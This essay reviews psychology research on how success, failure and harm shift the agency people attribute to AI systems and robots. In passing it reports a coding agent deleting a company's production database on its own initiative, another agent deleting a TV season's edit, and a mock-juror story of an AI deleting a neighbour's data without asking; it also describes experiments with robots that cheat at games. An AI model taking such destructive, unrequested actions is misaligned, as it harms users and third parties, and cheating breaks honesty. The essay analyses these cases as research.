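# How success and failure change the agency people attribute to AI systems

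## Agency, outcomes and how researchers measure them

People may describe the same AI system as an agent that plans, chooses and acts, or as a tool that a person or company uses. Psychologists use the term "perceived agency" for how far people judge that something can plan, choose and control what it does, whether or not it can. Researchers have studied perceived agency in animals, gods, robots and computers, and they disagree about whether outcomes change people's judgments.

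Suppose two firms use the same coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs commands with little supervision. At both firms, the agent meets the same login error during a routine job and runs the same command, which erases the customer database. The agent has no information about whether a copy exists elsewhere. One firm has a backup and is working again within the hour, while the other has none and loses years of records. It is hard to see how the agent could have "decided" to delete the data any more at the firm that lost it, since the backup sat on another server and played no part in what the agent did. Whether people judge the two cases alike is an empirical question.

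Something close to the example happened in April 2026. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, believed three months of reservations were lost, and wrote online that the agent "decided -- entirely on its own initiative" to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume. A day later, the hosting company, Railway, had restored the data from its disaster backups. In an interview that week, Crane referred to "these tools" and said he would keep using them every day.

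The PocketOS case does not establish that recovering the data changed the AI from an "agent" to a "tool" in people's descriptions. Railway's chief executive still spoke of a "rogue customer AI" after the recovery, and an angry post and a television interview differ in more than whether the data had been restored. Comparing PocketOS with a case that ended worse would not help much either. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of television, but that case involved a different agent with different permissions. Only an experiment can keep the AI's behaviour the same while changing the outcome.

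### Perceived agency and its neighbours

Experimenters ask about several things that sit close to perceived agency, and a result about one of them is easy to mistake for a result about another. Applied to the coding agent, the questions look like this:

| Term | Question about the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Perceived agency | Can it make plans, choose between actions and control what it does? |
| Experience | Can it feel pain or pleasure? |
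| Intentionality | Did it mean to destroy the records? |
| Causation | Did its command bring about the loss? |
| Responsibility | Is it answerable for what happened? |
| Blame | How much censure does it deserve for the loss? |
| Credit | How much praise does it deserve when the job goes well? |

People can reasonably answer some of these questions differently for the two firms. The command caused a permanent loss at only one firm, so blame may also vary with the size of the damage. Perceived agency concerns a lasting capacity of the system, which a backup on another server cannot change. Intentionality is harder to classify because it concerns a single act or result, and whether people call something intentional already depends partly on whether the result was bad (the side-effect effect).

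Judgments of causation change with how much agency a story gives the machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used three versions of a story in which an AI system makes money by hacking bank accounts. The user dictates both the goal and the hacking in one version, only the goal in another, and neither in the third. When the user had dictated the hacking, participants judged the user to be more of a cause than the AI. They may well have thought that a system without autonomy was only carrying out the user's act. But the experiment varied agency and measured causation. Finding that people call a machine the cause of an accident does not by itself measure how much agency they see in it.

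How much people blame an AI system also need not match how much agency they see in it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. They used the Path Model of Blame, in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a party caused it, was obliged to prevent it and could have prevented it. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some share of the fault. How much fault they gave it was almost unrelated to how much agency they saw in AI systems (a rank correlation of 0.12, with an interval that includes zero). However, the agency questions came at the end and asked jurors to set aside the systems in the stories and think of the chatbots they use themselves. The study therefore doesn't show how much agency they saw in the particular system they had just faulted.

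### The agency and experience dimensions

Much of the later measurement is based on a web survey that Gray, Gray and Wegner reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). The survey included thirteen characters, such as a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a frog, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expression and babble. In each survey, a respondent compared the characters two at a time on one of eighteen mental capacities or on one personal judgment, such as which character they liked more. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people. They then used principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, to find which capacities produced similar rankings of the characters.

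Two dimensions emerged, experience and agency. Experience covered eleven capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88% of the variance. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) describes the distinction more simply, as the capacity to sense and feel versus the capacity to plan and act. God, for instance, scored high on agency and low on experience.

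*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) words the planning item as which character is more capable of "making plans and working toward" a goal. The self-control item concerns "self-restraint over desires, emotions, or impulses", and the morality item concerns telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. Two of the experience items concern physical or emotional pain and getting hungry. None of these items mentions an event or its result.

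Respondents also tended to think that characters with more agency deserved more punishment. When asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, they gave answers that correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Their answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. The correlation of 0.82 measures something different from the 0.12 that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors. Gray and colleagues compared kinds of being, such as a frog and a grown woman, to which people attribute very different amounts of agency, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compared jurors who were all thinking about much the same chatbots.

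Studies of AI usually shorten the agency scale. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) covers fourteen AI systems and uses only two agency items, one on how far the system can plan and pursue goals and the other on how far it can control itself. Participants rated each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The ratings were consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). When Nguyen and colleagues asked nearly the same two questions about generative AI, the reliability was 0.60.

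That drop is a concern for anyone looking for an effect of outcomes. Someone who hears that an agent has wiped a database might well think it is better at pursuing a goal than they had thought, but worse at restraining itself. Averaging the two answers would then show no change.

*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) raises a deeper objection to treating agency as one thing. Each respondent in the 2007 survey compared many characters on one capacity. That method shows how people sort beings, which may differ from how they think a mind is organized. In Weisman and colleagues' first study, 405 people instead each judged one character, either a beetle or a robot, on forty capacities. The second study repeated the first with new participants, the third had each person judge both the beetle and the robot, and the fourth widened the set to 21 characters.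 All four studies produced three clusters, which the researchers named body, heart and mind. The 2007 survey's agency items fell into different clusters. Self-restraint and telling right from wrong were grouped with guilt and pride in the heart cluster, while working toward a goal and remembering were grouped with seeing and hearing in the mind cluster. The item about having intentions loaded on all three.

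Weisman and colleagues also reproduced the agency and experience dimensions using the original method, so neither result looks like a fluke. But an experiment on outcomes normally asks people about a single machine, which is closer to the 2017 design, so it should report planning and self-control separately.

### Four contrasts that the word "outcome" covers

Success and failure describe whether the system did its task. Winning and losing describe how a contest or gamble turned out for someone, often the person making the judgment. When a chess program beats its owner, for example, the program has succeeded at its task even though the owner has lost. Harm means that someone ended up worse off, while moral and immoral describe the act itself, regardless of its outcome.

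Whether an action achieves its goal, whether it causes harm and whether it is immoral are separate questions, and their answers diverge in almost every realistic case. In one story given to mock jurors, which resembles the two-firm example, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. The system finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to a neighbour's electronics business, which shares the server, has no backup and loses $100,000. The deletion succeeded in that it cleared space, but it seriously harmed a business that had no part in the request, though few people would call it wicked.

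Experimenters have used "valence", meaning whether an outcome is good or bad for someone, to cover many kinds of outcome. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, list studies in which the bad outcome was the participant's own loss in a game, a side effect that fell on other people, or an assault that did no harm because the victim was a robot. In their own experiment, six-month-old infants watched a mechanical claw either help a toy horse open a box or slam the lid shut. Slamming the lid counts as the negative case, even though the claw did what it moved to do and it was the horse that failed. Results from this design may therefore be weak evidence of how people attribute agency to a machine that breaks down.

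Strictly speaking, the two-firm example contrasts harm with no harm, since the command erased the database at both firms. It would contrast success with failure if the deletion cleared the login error at one firm but not the other, and something outside the agent caused the difference.

### The outcome-dependent shift

Let $A_F$ be the average perceived agency among people who learn that things went badly, and $A_S$ the average among people who learn that they went well, where both groups read about identical behaviour. The outcome-dependent shift is

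$$\Delta = A_F - A_S.$$

If people rate the coding agent's agency at 60 out of 100 after a failure and at 50 after a success, the shift is +10. The same subtraction works for harm and no harm, or for losing and winning, provided each shift is labeled with the two outcomes being compared.

"Identical behaviour" is a demanding condition. A robot that drops a cup has moved its hand differently from one that doesn't, so people who rate the two differently may be responding to the movement rather than the outcome. The outcome has to depend on something beyond the machine's control, as with the backup. The machine must also have the same information in both versions, or people could fairly conclude that it took a risk in only one of them.

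A study that contains only accidents measures $A_F$ but has no rating after a success to compare it with. If people give a rating of 60 after an accident, they might have given 40, 60 or 80 after a success, so failure could have raised the rating, left it unchanged or lowered it. A larger sample would not help, and neither would adding a human driver or a second machine for comparison, if everyone still reads about a crash. The mock-juror experiment was designed to study how people divide fault, and all four of its stories end in harm. In the data-loss story, 37.1% of the responses gave the AI some fault. One juror assigned it 65%, because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35%, saying that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". The first juror described the AI as an agent and the second described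 it as a tool. Both read the same story with the same ending, so the outcome can't be the only thing that affects which description people use.

### Outcome bias in judgments of people

People also judge other people by results, so any effect found with machines should be compared with that baseline. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked twenty students to rate a set of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. The students rated the decision itself from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and the average was 0.85 after success and −0.05 after death. Across seven matched pairs of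 cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a good outcome. Baron and Hershey define outcome bias as the rating after success minus the rating after failure, so its sign is opposite to that of $\Delta$.

Stating the 8% gives the judge and the decision-maker the same odds. This matters because, as Baron and Hershey accept, a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the judge knows less than the decision-maker did. Stating the odds also guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it had looked likely all along. Some students might still have suspected that the physician knew something extra, so a later experiment used money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. The bias remained, at about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Baron and Hershey also asked eight of the original students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no,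 but those seven showed the bias anyway.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They found a larger effect, with the decision rated 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. They also asked how responsible the decision-maker was for the choice, on a scale from 1 to 7. They expected this rating to be higher after failure, but it was higher after success, at 6.01 against 5.51. The bad outcome made the decision look worse and the person who made it look less responsible, which is a good reason not to use one measure as a substitute for another.

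Neither experiment included a group that heard no outcome, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unclear whether success raises the ratings or failure lowers them. Subtracting $A_S$ from $A_F$ leaves the same question open. Neither experiment measured perceived agency, presumably because nobody doubts that a physician can plan and choose. Whether a machine can is in doubt, and a low opinion of its decision could easily lower its ratings for planning or self-control. If the same effect appeared with people, a fall in a machine's ratings after failure would need no explanation specific to machines.

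### Four views of the shift

One view is that failure raises perceived agency, because a bad or unexpected event makes people look for something that meant it to happen, so $\Delta$ should be positive. A second is that a machine that has done damage seems less able to choose and control what it does, so $\Delta$ should be negative. A third is that people attribute agency to whatever they want to credit or blame, so the sign of $\Delta$ depends on who is judging and what they stand to lose. A fourth is that outcomes are fair evidence of agency when people know little about how a system works, so $\Delta$ should shrink towards zero as they learn what the system did and what information it had.

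## The view that failure makes a machine look more like an agent

When a car responds to its pedals, the driver has nothing to explain. If it lurches forward under braking, or stalls while starting, it can seem to have a mind of its own. Waytz and colleagues use this example to argue that people attribute intentions and desires to things that behave independently because these best explain the behavior. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago's business school, makes much the same point about a car that won't start, whose driver may plead with it and get angry.

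On this view, the failure should make Jeremy Crane more likely to say that a coding agent "decided" to delete his company's data. If the agent had fixed the login problem without deleting the data, Crane would have had little reason to ask what it had decided.

The view combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. People may look for a mind behind anything they failed to predict, whether good or bad. They may also look for one behind bad events even when good events were just as likely, which the psychologist Carey Morewedge named the negative agency bias.

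### Losses and unfair offers

In the first experiments of *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (Morewedge, 2009), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants judged whether the partner making the offer was a human or a computer. In Experiment 1A, they more often believed it was a human after an unusually bad offer than after an unusually good one. They still associated bad offers with humans in Experiment 1B, where the human partners had no financial stake in the game. This makes it less likely that participants were simply reasoning that a human wants to keep the money and a computer doesn't.

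The partner made the offers in these two experiments, so changing the participant's payoff also changed the partner's behaviour. The gambles in Experiments 2 and 3 come closer to changing only the outcome. Morewedge told participants that wins and losses were equally likely and asked them to judge whether another participant, who was impartial, had influenced the result. They were most likely to suspect this person's influence after a loss.

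According to Hamlin and Baron, Morewedge's participants attributed both neutral and good results to chance. If people treat neutral results like wins, the change in their judgment comes from losses, which $\Delta$ alone could not show.

The gambles are good evidence that bad outcomes make people think of an agent, but weaker evidence about machines. Morewedge asked whether an agent had been involved at all, not how well something can plan or control itself. In the ultimatum game, the computer was the mindless alternative, so a stingy offer made participants less inclined to think they were dealing with a machine. When a coding agent wipes a firm's database, the staff already know that a program issued the command. They might see the program as more of an agent, or they might suspect the people who built it, and Morewedge's results would fit either reaction.

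### Effectance motivation

The most developed explanation of why people see minds in machines that surprise them relies on effectance motivation, the psychologist Robert White's 1959 term for the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes how this wish could lead people to see a mind in a machine.

Suppose a machine does something that its user did not foresee and cannot control. The user wants to know why it happened and what will happen next, but doesn't know enough about the mechanism to work it out. The user knows in great detail how people behave, so they apply that knowledge to the machine and ask what it wanted or was trying to do. They use the answer to guess what it will do next, and feel more in control. This is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system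 by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

Waytz gives several reasons why thinking about mental states might satisfy the wish for control. Seeing motives behind scattered movements can turn them into a pattern. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, 30 people watched shapes move around a screen, and all but one described a human drama in which the shapes had intentions and feelings. When something does have mental states, knowing what it intends also helps to predict what it will do. And someone who knows little about a gadget may simply be reasoning from the most familiar thing that acts by itself, a human being.

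If this account is right, people should be more likely to see agency in something they can't control, even when nothing has gone wrong. Waytz describes an experiment in which some participants operated an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles, while others had no control over it. Participants without control were significantly more likely to describe the marbles as having intentions than those who operated the magnet, who rarely did so.

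*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) describes the main tests with machines. In one study, participants reported how often their computers malfunctioned and how far they thought of those computers as having minds. People whose computers malfunctioned more often saw more mind in them. This result bears most directly on failure, but it is only a correlation. People who already think of their computer as stubborn may remember more of its breakdowns. Someone who spends all day at a computer will also have seen more crashes than an occasional user, and more of everything else it does, so the correlation could come from heavier use rather than from failure.

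Three experiments in the same paper instead varied whether gadgets and robots operated predictably, and participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain imaging also showed more activity in regions that people use to think about other minds when participants evaluated the unpredictable machines. These experiments establish cause and effect better than the survey of computer owners does. However, a gadget can be unpredictable without failing, and because it behaves differently from a predictable one, people may have been responding to its behaviour rather than to any outcome.

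In another experiment, everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike. Because the groups differed only in payment, this is the cleanest evidence that wanting to predict a machine makes people see more of a mind in it. The result supports the mechanism but is not evidence about failure, because the effect did not require the robot to fail.

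The ratings in these studies also covered more than agency. Waytz defines anthropomorphism as attributing higher mental states, including feelings, beliefs and intentions, to nonhuman things. Someone who comes to think of an erratic alarm clock as moody attributes more experience, or capacity to feel, to it, but may not think it any more able to plan.

Seeing a mind in something seems to give people the sense of control that, according to the theory, they want. In a further study, participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of these in human terms and the other two objectively, and then felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Waytz leaves open whether they could actually predict them better.

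Effectance motivation supports the view that failure raises perceived agency only when the failure is unexpected. A coding agent that makes the same mistake on every job is failing, but its user knows what to expect. If it instead fixes a bug in a way nobody had thought of, it has succeeded, and its user may well want to know how. The theory predicts that the unexpected success will make the agent seem more mindful than the routine failure.

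It also suggests that the effect should fade as people get used to a technology. Phillips and de Visser (*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, 2026) expect early encounters with humanlike robots to produce richer attributions, because the robots are new and people know little about them. More exposure and a better understanding of how the robots work may then limit those attributions. If the same is true of software, the 2010 experiments could overstate how strongly a programmer who uses coding agents every day would react to one that misbehaves.

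### Surprise or badness

The main objection to the negative agency bias is that surprise might explain it. Computers work most of the time, so a breakdown is usually both bad and unexpected. If people look for a mind behind unexpected events, they will see one behind failures more often, even if the badness of a failure has no effect of its own.

Morewedge's gambles are a good test of this objection because participants knew that a loss was exactly as likely as a win, so a loss should have been no more surprising. People may expect to be lucky whatever the odds, but *When Bad Things Happen*, an account of the research from Carnegie Mellon University, where Morewedge then worked, reports that players were more likely to blame another person for a loss than to credit one for a win whether they had expected to win or to lose. The objection cannot easily explain why players who expected to lose,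 and so were not surprised when they did, still suspected someone.

Bad outcomes appear to matter in the gambles even when they aren't surprising, while unpredictability appears to matter in the gadget experiments even when nothing fails. Waytz and colleagues suggest that bad events seem more intentional because they make people search harder for causes, as unpredictable events also do. If so, surprise and badness can each trigger the same search, and evidence for one doesn't count against the other. A difficulty for this explanation is that the gambles measured whether people suspected a hidden person, while the gadget studies measured how much mind they saw in a machine in front of them.

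A direct test would vary both things for one machine. Suppose that some people learn that a coding agent completes 90% of jobs like the one it has just attempted, and others learn that it completes 10%. Within each group, half then learn that it succeeded and half that it failed, for reasons outside its control. Call the resulting shifts $\Delta_{90}$ and $\Delta_{10}$. If only surprise matters, then

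$$\Delta_{90} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{10} < 0,$$

because success is the surprising result for an agent that usually fails. If only badness matters, both shifts should be positive and of about the same size. If both matter, $\Delta_{90}$ should be clearly positive, and $\Delta_{10}$ should be smaller and could have either sign. The stated success rate might itself change how capable the agent seems, but that would not spoil the test, since each shift compares people who heard the same rate.

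Morewedge's explanation depends on the event being bad, not just surprising. In the university's account, Morewedge says that people would rather think someone intended an event than that it happened by pure chance, and that they find it more satisfying to blame someone else for a bad event than to blame themselves. For example, a person who loses an important file may feel that the computer is out to get them, yet give it no credit when files are easy to find. This explanation assumes that people have some pride to protect, so finding the bias in people too young to have any would count against it.

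### The cost of missing an agent

One explanation of the bias does not depend on pride. Hamlin and Baron give the example of a green tube in the grass. Someone who mistakes a hose for a snake might lose a lawn, but someone who mistakes a snake for a hose might die. A person who can't be sure which it is should therefore lean towards treating it as a snake.

The reasoning is easy to make exact. Let $p$ be the probability that the thing is an agent, $C_m$ the cost of missing an agent that is there, and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Treating it as an agent is the better bet when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, which is the same as

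$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If missing a snake is 99 times as bad as jumping away from a hose, it makes sense to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. This is a good policy even though most of the jumps will be false alarms.

This shows why people might see too many agents, but it doesn't explain why bad events should have more effect than good ones. It can explain that only if the harm from missing an agent depends on what has just happened. An agent that has done harm may do it again, so failing to notice it could be very harmful. Failing to notice a helpful agent usually does less harm, because the help has already arrived. $C_m$ is therefore larger after a bad event, and the threshold is lower. In-Mind's *CEO’s, morality, and minds* argues similarly that people use different thresholds for seeing intent in good and bad behaviour, and may be better off for doing so.

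I think the weak point in this argument is the step from action to belief.

The inequality gives the conditions under which a person should act as though an agent were present, but they can do so without believing that one is. Someone can step back from a hose while thinking it is probably a hose. When people answer a question about how well a machine can plan, however, they report a belief. The caution can explain their answers only if it is part of how people perceive things as well as how they decide what to do. If it is built into perception, it might appear very early in life.

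### Infants and the mechanical claw

Hamlin and Baron looked for the bias in six-month-olds. Their first experiment had two groups of 20 infants, after they excluded 19 others, mostly for fussiness. Each infant twice saw the mechanical claw either help the toy horse open the box or push the lid shut.

Infants can't rate agency, so the researchers measured how long they looked. After the scene with the box, the same claw reached repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a ball rather than a bear, until the infant's attention had fallen by half or the claw had made 14 reaches. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. In the test events that followed, the claw either moved along its old path and picked up the bear or moved along a new path and picked up the ball.

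Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect. An infant who thought the claw wanted the ball should therefore look longer when it took the bear than when it only changed its path, while an infant who saw the claw as just a moving object would have no reason to. Earlier research had found that infants look longer at a change of toy when a human hand does the reaching, but not when an ordinary claw does.

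Infants who had seen the claw shut the box looked for an average of 4.95 seconds when it took the new toy and 3.99 seconds when it took the old toy by a new path. Sixteen of the 20 looked longer at the new toy. Among those who had seen the claw help, the averages were 3.91 and 4.33 seconds, and only nine of the 20 looked longer at the new toy. Infants seem to have treated the claw as having a goal only if they had seen it shut the box.

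The slamming lid might have caught the infants' attention for other reasons. After the scenes with the box, infants who saw it shut looked for an average of 8.1 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for those who saw it open. The effect remained after adjusting for this difference. In a second experiment, a third claw replaced the horse, and 40 new infants saw a claw either open the box or shut it. The movements were the same, but Hamlin and Baron expected that infants would not see the third claw as trying to do anything, so that neither result would be good or bad for anyone. This time, neither group distinguished a new toy from a new path. Eleven of the 20 infants who saw the box shut looked longer at the new toy, as did nine of the 20 who saw it open.

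If the result is right, it counts against explanations based on pride, because six-month-olds are presumably not trying to save face. Hamlin and Baron also argue that infants are unlikely to have learned the bias from experience. Most of what happens to babies comes from adults who feed, change and comfort them, so experience should teach them to associate agents with good outcomes.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Hamlin and Baron report that they started with 16 infants in each group, found a significant effect in one group and a marginal difference between the groups, and then added four infants to each. Adding participants after a first test and then testing again makes a false positive more likely, so the reported p-values are too low. The control experiment is also less conclusive than it seems, because finding an effect with the horse and none with the third claw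 doesn't show that the two experiments differ. The direct comparison between them was only marginal (p = 0.09, or 0.057 for the infants who saw the box shut). A replication would need more infants and a sample size fixed in advance.

### Robots that cheat

Experiments with cheating robots test whether adults see more agency in a machine that makes them lose. In 2010, Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand to the winning shape. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, report that people in that experiment spoke more words to the cheating robots, which the researchers took as a sign of perceived agency. People also saw more agency in the robot when it changed its hand than when it lied about the result. Both kinds of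 cheating took a win from the player, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. Changing its hand looks like an attempt to win, but a false announcement may pass for a scoring error.

In 2015, Litoiu and colleagues varied who gained from the robot's cheating. As Yasuda and colleagues describe it, the robot cheated to win, to lose, to tie when it was winning, or to tie when it was losing. Players were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other version. This is further evidence against surprise as the whole explanation, because a robot that cheats to lose is at least as strange as one that cheats to win.

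Litoiu and colleagues concluded that people have a "cheating detector", a sensitivity that evolved to protect them from exploitation. The negative agency bias would also explain the result, since cheating to win is worst for the player. But in rock-paper-scissors the player's loss is also the robot's success. A robot that cheats to win has an obvious goal and achieves it, while the player can't easily tell what a robot that cheats to lose is trying to do. People may have been responding to the successful pursuit of a goal, regardless of who it harmed. This is a serious problem for anyone asking whether failure makes a machine look like an agent, because the robot that won seemed most like one.

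In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014), 179 participants with nothing at stake watched videos of Battleship, a game in which each player tries to sink the other's hidden ships. One of the players, called Kevin, was a human for 87 participants and a robot for the other 92. Every participant saw one video in which Kevin played honestly and another in which Kevin cheated by moving a ship out of danger and calling a hit a miss. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of the robot's intentionality rose from 4.91 when it was honest to 5.29 when it cheated, while the human's rose from 5.02 to 5.81.

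Kevin won the game in both videos, so they differed in behaviour but not in outcome. An experiment on outcomes would need to keep the behaviour the same and vary the result. The higher ratings must have come from the cheating itself, which is also reasonable evidence that the robot could follow the game. Cheating also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent (5.22 against 4.95), although it made the human seem slightly less so (4.48 against 4.68). Ullman and colleagues suggest that people found cheating novel and surprising in a robot, but warn that the single question about intentionality may have confused participants.

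Yasuda and colleagues asked whether any breach of social norms would have the same effect as cheating. Breaking a norm might suggest a mind because it needs more explanation than following one. For example, dropping an empty container in the street invites questions about a person's character, whereas putting it in the bin is what people do. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot, which an experimenter controlled from another room. The first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20, the robot did something unusual, which differed between four groups of 20 players. It changed its hand and claimed the win in one group, swore in the second, told players they were bad at the game in the third, and stretched its hand in the fourth, as a control.

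Cheating, swearing and insults all produced strong emotional reactions. Players in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words during the two unusual rounds, compared with 15% in the insult group, 10% in the swearing group and 7% in the control group. After the game, coders who did not know which group each player was in read the players' written descriptions of the robot and found significantly more descriptions of it as an agent in the cheating group than in the control group. The cheating group did not differ significantly from the swearing or insult groups on this measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that cheating affects perceived agency more than swearing or insults do.

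The insults were unpleasant for the player but didn't change the result of the round, so they help show whether unpleasantness alone makes a robot seem like an agent. The insult group did not differ clearly from the control group, which suggests that unpleasantness is not enough, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Yasuda and colleagues also point out that the robot repeated the same insult or curse word for word, which may have made it seem more mechanical, while its cheating had to respond to what the player did.

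Brian Scassellati, a computer scientist at Yale, is an author of all four cheating studies, so they support one another but are not independent replications. They do not show what would happen if a robot played in exactly the same way and won or lost by luck, which is the comparison that corresponds to $\Delta$.

### Failures of effort and of ability

A robot that cheats does something wrong skilfully, but many machines fail because they can't do the job. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) compared robots that seemed to fail from lack of effort with robots that seemed to fail from lack of ability. Observers attributed significantly more agency to the robots that seemed not to be trying. They also held those robots more responsible, though the difference was smaller. All of the robots failed, so the experiment can't show whether either kind seemed more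 like an agent than a robot that succeeded.

It does suggest that people react differently to different failures. A coding agent that searches for a bug and can't find it seems to lack ability, and its user may just consider it a poor tool. An agent that deletes the wrong storage volume with a working command has shown that it can act effectively, but it seems to lack care. The view that failure raises perceived agency is more plausible for the deletion than for the failed search. But a deletion can do serious harm, and some experiments have found that people see less of a mind in a machine that causes harm.

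## The view that causing harm makes a machine look less like an agent

In two of three experiments, Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people attributed less agency to a violent robot than to one that tried to help or did harm by accident. A care robot that attacks an elderly man does something unexpected, causes harm and breaks a very serious norm, so people should have attributed more agency to the violent robot if these things make a machine look like an agent.

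### Moral typecasting and dehumanization

The experiments tested two competing theories. In moral typecasting theory, which the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2009, people understand a moral act as something one party does to another. The moral agent, who acts, must be able to plan and carry things out, and the moral patient, who is acted on, must be able to feel. Casting a robot as the moral agent should therefore raise its perceived agency, whether the act is kind or cruel. Deliberate harm should raise it more than accidental harm, because an accident fits the pattern less well.

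Dehumanization theory predicts the opposite, that cruelty makes a machine seem less like an agent. According to the theory, people deny wrongdoers some of the qualities they associate with being human, including some that belong to agency. Swiderska and Küster cite six experiments by Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza in which people attributed less agency to malevolent characters than to benevolent or neutral ones. The theory can apply to a robot if people first attribute some humanlike qualities to it, which they can then take back.

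Each participant saw one version of a scene in which an elderly man falls or is about to fall, and rated the robot (or, in some animations, the human) on scales from 1 to 7. The agency score was the average of seven items on planning, control over actions, memory, communication, influence over situations, understanding others, and understanding right from wrong.

| Format | Participants | What the character did | Perceived agency | How intentional it seemed |
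|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 125 | Attacked the man, or failed to support him | Lower after the attack (p = 0.011) | 2.86 and 2.40 |
| Images | 112 | Attacked with a bat, reached out to help, or did nothing | No significant difference (p = 0.262) | 5.89, 4.71 and 4.92 |
| Animations | 129 | Kicked the man over, or ran to help him | Lower after the kick (p < 0.001) | 6.30 and 4.52 |

In the text experiment, the attack lowered the agency score by about half a standard deviation. But participants rated the attack as nearly as accidental as the failure to help, so they may have pictured a malfunction. People could give a malfunctioning robot a lower agency score because it has lost control of what it does, without dehumanizing it.

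The images had no clear effect on ratings of agency, but they did affect ratings of experience. Participants rated the helpful robot at 3.39 on experience, the violent one at 2.67 and the one that did nothing at 2.42. Since the violent robot scored no lower than the idle one, the difference seems to come from helping raising the ratings rather than violence lowering them. Swiderska and Küster suggest that the helpful robot's face may have looked afraid for the man, and that the bat may have drawn attention away from the violent robot's mind.

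The animations gave the strongest result. The reported test statistic implies that participants rated the robot that kicked the man almost 0.9 standard deviations lower on agency than the robot that helped him, or roughly one point on the seven-point scale. Some participants saw a human kick or help the man instead, and the difference was about as large for the human (p = 0.714 for the interaction). Averaged over both kinds of behaviour, the human scored 4.50 on agency and the robot 4.35, although the human scored far higher on experience (5.32 against 2.91). If people also attribute less agency to a violent human, the effect can be explained without anything specific to machines.

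Participants who watched the animations thought the kick was more intentional than the attempt to help, but they attributed less agency to the robot that kicked. Asking only whether the robot meant to do it, and treating the answer as a measure of agency, would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The content of the agency scale could be one reason for the split. People who watch a robot kick an old man have good reason to doubt that it understands right from wrong, and perhaps that it understands other people. They could rate it low on those items while thinking it just as capable of planning. Weisman and colleagues found that moral capacities and the pursuit of goals belong to different clusters when people judge a single character, so an average across all seven items could hide this pattern.

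None of the three experiments measures $\Delta$, because the robot's behaviour changed in each. In the animations, the man falls whether the robot kicks him or runs to help, and participants thought he would suffer in both cases (6.41 after the kick and 5.38 after the attempt to help). The two cases differed most in malice. Few people suspect a coding agent of malice when it wipes a database. The closest match to that case in these experiments is the robot that failed to support the man, which received the higher of the two agency scores in the text experiment.

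The same researchers also studied harm done to robots. In *Seeing the mind of robots* (Küster and Swiderska, 2020), 253 people saw a human or robotic face with either a taser pointed at it or a flower held out to it. The gesture made no significant difference to how much mind people saw in the face, although dehumanization theory predicts that a hostile gesture would reduce it. People saw more mind in faces with a visible burn. Harm that a robot suffers may therefore have a different effect from harm that it does, but this study measured experience and consciousness, not agency.

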